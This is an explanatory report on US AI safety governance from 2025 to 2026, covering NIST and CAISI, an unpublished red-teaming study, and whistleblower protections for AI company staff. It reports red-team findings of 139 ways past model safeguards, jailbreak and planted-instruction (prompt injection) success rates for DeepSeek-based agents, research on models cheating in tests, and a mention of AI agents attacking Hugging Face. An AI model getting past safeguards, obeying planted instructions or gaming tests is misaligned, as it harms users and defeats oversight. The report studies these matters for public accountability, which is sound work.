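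On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its staff, and that the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure but said officials had not yet settled the scope of the cuts. The plan covered employees on probation, usually those in their first year or two in a job, because agencies can dismiss them more easily. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new.

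The actual cuts in early March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 people on probation, including 42 who worked in the offices that subsidise American chip factories, according to Axios (2025). None were technical staff. The cuts do not look like a campaign against AI testers, because the administration spared NIST's scientists while dismissing people on probation across the whole government. But for nearly two weeks the institute's researchers had good reason to expect dismissal, whatever they were working on. Axios also noted that private companies were keen to hire people with their skills, so the threat alone could lead researchers to leave NIST.

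According to press reports, NIST also revised its research partnership agreements that March, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the subjects on which partners could contribute. Companies, universities and campaign groups work with the institute under these agreements as members of a consortium, which had about 280 members by late 2024.

Because the new agreement dropped fairness, partners may never propose a study of it, though a university could still do one without NIST. Congress had told NIST to support guidelines for detecting bias, and the change made partners less likely to help with that duty.

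The wording also doesn't reliably show what work is being done. In 2026 NIST revived a consortium group on chemical and biological security, a subject most researchers would consider part of AI safety. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting changes to the consortium. The administration seems to have objected more to research on discrimination and misinformation, and to the word "safety", than to testing for weapons risks.

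### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

A report on attacks against commercial AI systems is this period's clearest known case of finished research that stayed unpublished. It came out of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme NIST launched in spring 2024 to study how AI systems behave in realistic use. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) describes three kinds of work: testing models in the laboratory, trying them with ordinary users, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

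The organisers give their own account in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, first held an online round in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people did. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second round at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in late October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells a Wired investigation, puts the number of researchers in that round at about 40.

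Four companies had applied to have their systems tested: Meta, with its Llama language model; Anote, with a platform for building AI models; Synthesia, which makes talking video avatars; and Robust Intelligence, with a product meant to protect other AI systems. The testers worked in two teams. They first tried to make the systems misbehave in six ways taken from NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, which covers dangers such as disinformation and leaks of private data. Then they judged whether the guide had been useful.

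The testers recorded 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal information or gave advice on cyberattacks. The testers also found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to use. Because the figure of 139 counts methods rather than attempts, it does not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The criticism of the guide may have been more useful to the public, because many organisations besides the four companies rely on NIST's advice.

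The report was complete, but NIST never released it. One of the testers confirmed this in a short note on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication* (2025). The tester wrote that the report had documented the weaknesses and attacks, gave the date as January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". The note is good evidence that the report existed and stayed unpublished, but it contains no inside information about why.

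Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, the agency censored itself while Biden's appointees still ran the Commerce Department, with officials guessing at what their next superiors might dislike.

The change of president may not be the whole explanation. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and that it reminded them of the earlier suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST may already have been reluctant to publish unflattering tests of companies whose cooperation it needed, and the election may have given it another reason. This is a guess, because The Decoder does not report who had made publication difficult or how.

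One participant suspected that political hostility to diversity, equity and inclusion efforts had blocked the report. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to the risk of AI helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Both theories fit the new administration's priorities. They explain the original decision only if officials under Biden anticipated those priorities, but they more convincingly explain why nobody released the report later.

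There could also be an innocent explanation, such as a company asking for time to repair its product or a reviewer finding that many of the 139 methods were nearly identical. Neither problem would justify withholding the whole report permanently, especially since the companies had sent representatives to the event and could have learned of the weaknesses there. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. Without a named decision-maker or a written reason, outsiders cannot check whether the review was fair. Suppression is the most likely explanation because the testimony about the new administration comes from several people, but all of them spoke anonymously.

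The organisers did present the exercise in public a year later, at the same conference. Kennedy and colleagues describe its design in print but leave the results to their talk, and they call the government partner in Arlington "undisclosed". In November 2025 NIST also published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the programme's pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, and its three test scenarios were much less sensitive: an assistant that should not spoil television plots, a meal planner and a travel guide. NIST thus published the procedure for testing mild failures and withheld a report on serious weaknesses in well-known products. One would expect this if NIST was avoiding trouble, but two reports are too few to establish that it was.

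### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 and called for voluntary standards that the rest of the world would adopt. On 3 June he renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

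The institute Lutnick was renaming had no power to regulate anyone, and companies took part voluntarily. His complaint fits Biden's executive order better, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But Trump had revoked that order more than four months before the renaming.

CAISI remained within NIST and kept much of its earlier mandate, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for national security risks. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also gave it the new tasks of evaluating "adversary AI systems", checking them for backdoors, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

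Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that had opposed the cuts at NIST, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. Carvao (2025), a researcher at Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right that the testing continued. But Carvao's reading better fits the instruction to resist foreign regulation, because a scientific unit that also defends an industry has a reason to avoid findings that would support regulating it.

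In July the White House's AI Action Plan gave NIST a more direct instruction. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide it had written under the 2021 law. The instruction concerned guidance rather than a finding, the 2021 law does not require the framework to cover those subjects, and a new government may want different advice. But companies use the framework to decide which harms to look for, and a company that follows the revised version may never test whether its model spreads falsehoods about an election. The instruction gave no scientific reason for dropping the three topics.

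The plan also called for the kind of red teaming that the ARIA testers had done. Their report had been ready for about six months when the White House published the plan, and NIST could have released the report as a worked example.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In autumn 2025 CAISI published its best-known work of the year, a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 sets of tests. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose low-cost models had become popular worldwide that January. The Action Plan had called for CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

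The American models did better on nearly every set, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, were on average 12 times as likely to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had planted in their work when they were built on that DeepSeek model as when they were built on the American ones. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American models did.

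The security results were useful to anyone thinking of building on DeepSeek's models. The test of political claims was less even-handed. It measured agreement only with the Chinese government's claims, so an American model could not lose points for repeating the US government's. That is a reasonable way to test for Chinese influence, which CAISI had been asked to do, but it cannot show which models are more truthful about politics in general.

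Lutnick used the report to promote American AI, saying that it showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement shows why a commerce secretary would welcome the measurements, but it does not make them wrong. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model up to that time, though still behind the leading American ones. A unit that wanted only to belittle Chinese AI might have left out the model's rank among Chinese models.

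A national-security mandate may well explain the choice of subject. Lutnick had announced the work on foreign systems in June, before CAISI published any of these results, and a government has good reason to find out whether a rival's software is safe to use. Security testing also began before the Trump administration. In November 2024 Raimondo set up a taskforce, led by the institute, for government experts to jointly conduct national security risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wanted to make CAISI permanent, told a hearing that the unit had performed "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk. DeepSeek's models are also easier to test because anyone can download them, whereas CAISI needs permission to test an unreleased American model and may have to keep the company's secrets.

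CAISI did publish on other subjects, including competitions to attack AI systems and how models cheat in tests, a problem for developers everywhere. This work appears on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. CAISI also kept testing American products. With UK AISI, it examined OpenAI's systems, including an AI agent, and its work helped to uncover two new weaknesses, according to a CyberScoop report based on OpenAI's own blog. OpenAI could therefore decide how to present its weaknesses to the public, whereas the government had disclosed DeepSeek's.

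CAISI's stated priorities make this difference more worrying. At a March 2026 meeting, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's areas of focus, including supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. A tester with those goals has a reason to publish a Chinese model's failures in full but let an American company announce its own failures.

Political leaders therefore chose the subject, but they did so openly and for a legitimate government purpose. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered the DeepSeek results or told CAISI what to find. It is unclear whether CAISI would have published an equally detailed report if the American models had done worse, because the leading American models came out ahead in both of its 2025 evaluations of Chinese models.

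## Exit agreements and whistleblower law for AI company staff, 2024 to 2026

If neither a company nor the government publishes an unwelcome finding about an AI model, the public may hear of it only from someone who worked on the model. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company.

### OpenAI's exit terms

AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. This equity "vests", or becomes the employee's, in instalments, usually over several years. Employees who resign normally keep their vested equity and give up the rest. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could turn vested equity into cash only in sales the company arranged.

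OpenAI's equity terms required employees to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity, even if it had vested. A general release is usually a promise not to sue an employer over past events, but the one OpenAI sent to departing staff also contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Employees had accepted the equity terms, often years earlier, without seeing that promise.

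Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. In a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, she wrote that it barred former employees for life from criticizing the company and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. In two cases Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) described the threat to vested equity as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called it "egregious and unusual".

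Employers often offer departing staff extra money for a promise of silence, and staff can refuse it without losing anything. At OpenAI, however, staff who refused stood to lose pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he had estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. Signing would have let him keep the equity but barred him from saying publicly that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached AGI. Even after he refused, the confidentiality agreement he had signed as an employee still bound him.

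The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he also said that the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

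Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it wide powers over former employees' stakes. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took his signature to suggest that he did know. He may have signed without reading every clause, but in that case nobody at the top of the company was checking what it threatened to do to its former staff.

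Within a week of the first report, OpenAI sent former employees a memo stating that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless it had also agreed not to disparage them, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity.

OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity could silence people even if the company never carried it out. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back any vested equity, which may well be true, but nobody knows how many people signed and kept quiet. OpenAI withdrew the terms because of bad publicity, without an order from a court or regulator.

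### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees were among the few people who could provide this information, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

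The letter made four demands:

1. Companies should not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They should set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise. Staff should be able to verify that it really was anonymous.
3. They should let current and former staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
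4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories limited the fourth demand, which companies were bound to dislike most. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

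The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. In the hypothetical hacking case, the model gives usable help in 30 of 100 attempts. If no law forbids a company from selling such a model, a tester who warns the authorities has reported a danger but not a crime. Most American states protect private employees only when they report a breach of law, but New York also protects people who report a serious danger to public health or safety.

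All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former employees. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat less than two weeks earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. The signatories had asked the companies for voluntary promises, which a company can later withdraw. California was the first state to put some of the protections they sought into a law specifically about AI.

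### Who and what California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it adds whistleblower rules to the state's labour code. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers above the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one also above the revenue threshold.

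California's statewide rules already allowed any employee of these companies in the state to report a breach of the law to the authorities. Because SB 53 created new legal duties, an employee can now also tell the state attorney general that a large developer has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, has not followed its own published safety framework, or has failed to report a serious incident within 15 days.

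SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", who can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and theft of a model's internal parameters that leads to injury or property damage. The Institute for Law & AI thought most staff whose work relates to safety were probably covered, perhaps including information security staff, but that a court might read the definition more narrowly. An economist or a product manager who discovers a danger probably does not qualify. It is also unclear whether the definition includes former employees.

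The danger has to be "specific and substantial" and has to result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
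- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that under this definition a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to one person. The threshold is also hard to apply because nobody can calculate in advance how many people a new kind of accident will hurt. The definition covers autonomous cyberattacks, but an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might attack Hugging Face in July 2026 would also have needed reason to expect $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties to be sure of protection.

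Covered employees can take these concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law does not specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. It does not explicitly protect someone who goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. It must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But if only a few people know about a problem, the company may easily guess who reported it, and SB 53 does not expressly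 stop it from trying to find out.

Anyone acting in good faith can use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger or breach exists. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then dismissed them.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under much the same rules of proof as federal employees, with the heavier burden on the company, according to the text of the whistleblower section at FindLaw. Before the trial, a judge can order the company to stop the retaliation temporarily, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

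California can fine a company only $10,000 for each violation of SB 53's whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee may win damages, but few people want to sue a company that can afford far better lawyers.

Before passing SB 53, lawmakers removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Removing contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either. The Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

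### A researcher whose paper the company blocks

Suppose a company in California runs the hypothetical hacking test and refuses to let the researcher publish the result. SB 53 does not treat the refusal as retaliation, and it gives no official the power to order publication. The researcher can only report the paper's findings to the authorities, and only some findings qualify.

This finding probably would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Here the model is helping people who have decided to break into a network. The researcher would instead need to find a breach of the law. For example, the researcher could report the company for releasing the model without fixing such failures if it had promised in its published safety framework to fix them before release.

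A paper showing that the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be much easier to report. A covered employee could take it to the attorney general, and the company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop them. But the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. The whistleblower section also does not require the office to publish anything, so the public might remain unaware of the danger.

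If a company blocked a paper predicting large job losses, as OpenAI's economists feared, SB 53 would be of almost no use. Unemployment is not a catastrophic risk under the statute, and a company can lawfully decline to publish an economic forecast.

### The federal bill

Sayidali and colleagues preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard taken from the law for federal employees, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover breaches of federal law and security weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill includes former employees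 and independent contractors, two groups that SB 53 excludes or leaves in doubt.

The researcher with the hacking result would have a reasonable case under this bill, because it makes no difference whether a human directs the attack. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep a dispute out of court. But the researcher would still have to report internally, to federal authorities, or to Congress. Like SB 53, the bill would not give researchers a right to publish.

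The bill was still pending in autumn 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes eventually. In July, the Senate voted against opening debate on the defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block.

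In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, and Obernolte hoped for a floor vote on a combined version in December. If Congress overrode the reporting duties in California's SB 53 without creating equivalent federal ones, employees would have fewer breaches to report, even if federal whistleblower protection was otherwise broader.

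### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers staff, contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. The Institute for Law & AI noted that, unlike SB 53, the directive also covers family members, and that this matters in places where couples often both work in AI.

Unlike SB 53 and Grassley's bill, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. They can do so if they first reported to an authority that did not take appropriate action, generally within three months. They can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authority would probably ignore the report or fail to protect them. People who meet these conditions can also disclose a trade secret if they need to do so to reveal the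 breach.

This protection covers only reports of breaches of EU law, the kind of limit that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about. The limit may matter less in the EU because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A danger that is lawful in most of the United States may therefore be evidence of a breach in Europe. A researcher whose company blocked the hacking paper could argue that the company had ignored a risk it was legally required to address.

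The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher with an American contract in San Francisco probably could not rely on it. It also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, but British law already protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

The table shows whether a researcher could report each blocked finding to the authorities with legal protection.

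| Blocked finding | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon | Yes, for covered employees, if it could cause mass casualties | Probably | Yes, if it indicates a breach of the AI Act |
| A model helps people hack in 30 of 100 attempts | Only if it indicates a breach of law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if it indicates a breach of the AI Act |
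| AI will probably reduce employment in many occupations | No | No | No |

### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It explains how staff can report suspected breaches of law or company policy, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.

Anthropic made more specific promises that month in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements until mid-2024, and later told the people who had signed them that they could speak. Google's public code of conduct, which covers the whole business, bans retaliation against staff who report breaches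 but has no special rules on the dangers of AI.

Anthropic's promise is closest to the letter's first demand, because it dealt with both the silence and the secrecy that OpenAI's old agreement had required. OpenAI had reached a similar position by dropping the clause. None of these policies met the fourth demand, since the companies did not agree to tolerate the publication of confidential information after internal channels had failed. A company-run hotline also falls short of the independent body in the second demand. These limits can matter a great deal, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 in a dispute over what they could tell someone outside the company.

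### What leaving still costs

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In a post on X that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and said neither was acting responsibly, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

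Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, so he left with none. This differs from Kokotajlo's case, because Anthropic did not threaten to take anything Coxon had already earned. He gave up future pay under a schedule that is common in the industry, and neither he nor Anthropic said how much it was worth. But a vesting schedule can also encourage silence, because an employee with the same worries could decide to wait two months for the first instalment, and then wait again for the next.

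The sacrifice made Coxon more credible, since he no longer gained when Anthropic's value rose. He still held equity in OpenAI, but his criticism of that company could only have hurt its value. His evidence was less specific than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what competition would lead companies to do later.

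Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he gave a general warning and did not report any particular wrongdoing. SB 53 would have done little for him, because a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee and a post on X is not a protected report. He does not seem to have needed the protection, since he had already resigned. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Such a reply from a serving manager suggests that Anthropic's staff could criticise the company quite freely, at least in general terms, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could publish an unwelcome test result.

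OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows why retaliation is so hard to prove. In the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues saw a pattern in such cases, but the timing alone does not establish which account is true. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof was designed for this kind of dispute, but her concerns as reported were not about catastrophic risk, so she would have had to show that she had reported a breach of law.

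### Secrets and grievances

One objection to broader protection is that employees will give away valuable secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill largely avoid this by limiting protected reports to recipients, such as an attorney general, who do not compete with AI companies. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. A trade secret would help another company copy a system, while an internal email about ignoring a failed safety test is confidential but would not help a competitor build anything.

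The objection is stronger for dangers like those OpenAI's three dismissed researchers saw in its new designs, because an employee could hardly explain them to an official without describing part of the design. The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 has no confidentiality requirements for reports to outside authorities, which should worry both the company and the employee. Requiring officials to keep technical details secret would resolve most of the companies' complaint, and the public would lose little if officials could still announce the danger.

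Companies can also reasonably fear that an employee who expects to lose their job will file a safety report first and then claim retaliation. SB 53 makes this tempting because the company has to meet the higher standard of proof, and a judge can temporarily block a dismissal if there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The company might then have to keep someone it no longer trusts. But the employee must have reasonable grounds for the report, and the company can still punish unrelated misconduct. An employer that recorded the employee's poor work before the report would have a good defence. The federal bill, unlike the programme for securities fraud, does not pay people for reporting, so a dishonest employee would have less to gain.

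A grievance also does not make a report false. The people most willing to report a danger have often already fallen out with their managers, but an investigator can check a test result without judging the tester's motives. Checking it requires officials who understand the test. The Institute for Law & AI urged California to give its attorney general and its emergency services office access to AI specialists. Without such specialists, an official who received a report of 30 failures in 100 attempts would probably have to ask the company what the figure meant.

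## What became of the federal protections in 2025 and 2026

A company researcher in California can sue an employer who retaliates, but a federal scientist usually has to start with the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel and the board's chair within days of each other. In May he replaced the rules on scientific integrity. By the summer of 2026 he had made about 8,000 career officials easier to dismiss, and the Supreme Court had ruled that a president may remove the heads of some agencies set up to be independent at will.

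### The 2025 science order

Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* on 23 May 2025. It lists nine standards for federal research. The work should be reproducible, transparent and collaborative across disciplines. Researchers should be open about error and uncertainty, question their own assumptions, frame hypotheses that evidence could disprove, submit to unbiased peer review, accept negative results and have no conflicts of interest.

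Few scientists would object to any of these. The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind scientific information likely to have a "clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private decisions, where law, secrecy and practicality allow. An AI tester could reasonably argue that this covers a finding about a widely used model.

The dispute is mainly about enforcement. The order returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office, until they wrote new ones. It also required them to undo the appointments and offices they had created under Biden's 2021 memorandum, which had put a senior career employee in charge of scientific integrity. A "senior appointee" chosen by the head of the agency now runs the process for handling alleged violations. That person must be a presidential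 appointee, someone acting as one, or a political member of the senior executive service. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline if they also broke agency policy. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to.

After Hurricane Dorian, NOAA's scientific integrity officer gave the complaints to an independent panel, and a career official made the final decision. Under the new order, an appointee chosen by the agency head would be in charge of such complaints. For NOAA and NIST, the agency head is probably the commerce secretary. In 2019 the commerce secretary was Wilbur Ross, who had approved the statement in dispute.

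The administration began its case for the order with examples of science that it thought earlier officials had misused. CDC guidance on reopening schools during the Covid-19 pandemic had included edits by a teachers' union. The government's fisheries service had relied on a worst-case projection for right whales that the service itself believed was very likely wrong, and an appeals court rejected the resulting opinion. Agencies had also used a climate scenario that assumed implausibly high coal use. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), the administration said it wanted to rebuild public trust. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order as "a sea-change in national policy" that confronted the failure of many studies to replicate (CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive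 order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*).

The school guidance and the whale opinion are both fair examples. Anyone who objected to an oil-industry lawyer editing climate reports should also want to know what a union changed in the school guidance, and in the whale opinion officials had picked an assumption they did not believe. These are good reasons for open records and honest statements of uncertainty, but not for having a political appointee judge the complaints.

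FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, made this objection in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025). It complained that the order contained nothing to prevent political interference before publication, and that an appointee would decide when findings needed to be "corrected". The first complaint is slightly too strong, because the order directs agencies to protect employees from efforts to deter "alternative scientific opinions", and the policies from before 2021 already barred press officers from telling scientists to alter findings. But those older policies applied only until agencies replaced them, and the Commerce Department's 2026 replacement does not define interference or suppression.

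The second complaint is harder to answer. A manager who dislikes the finding that a model gave hackers usable help in 30 of 100 attempts could allege that the tester failed to convey the uncertainty. An appointee with no training in AI could then decide whether the report needed correcting. The order also discourages agencies from basing decisions on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios. This wording applies to agencies' decisions and does not forbid research, but an official could use it to dismiss safety testers' results, because testers often look for rare failures with severe consequences.

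CAISI's scientists may not even benefit from the disclosure rules. The order applies to work related to national security only as far as the agency head decides it should, and CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### The Special Counsel and the board

Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, on 7 February 2025, less than a year into his five-year term. The law allowed a president to remove him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House gave no such reason. A federal judge reinstated him, but in March an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit the next day.

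In his last weeks in office, Dellinger was challenging the dismissal of probationary federal employees. Raymond Limon, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, temporarily stopped six of those dismissals shortly before he retired, according to Government Executive's *Labor board member retires, leaving a razor-thin quorum* (2025). After Dellinger left, his office dropped the challenges. Trump made Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative and a member of his cabinet, acting Special Counsel, although Congress had designed the office to be independent of the president.

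Limon's retirement left the board with two of its three members. Trump had dismissed one of them, former chair Cathy Harris, in February, but a judge had reinstated her. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep her out of office during her lawsuit, which left the board with one member and no quorum. The board regained its quorum in October, when the Senate confirmed a second member.

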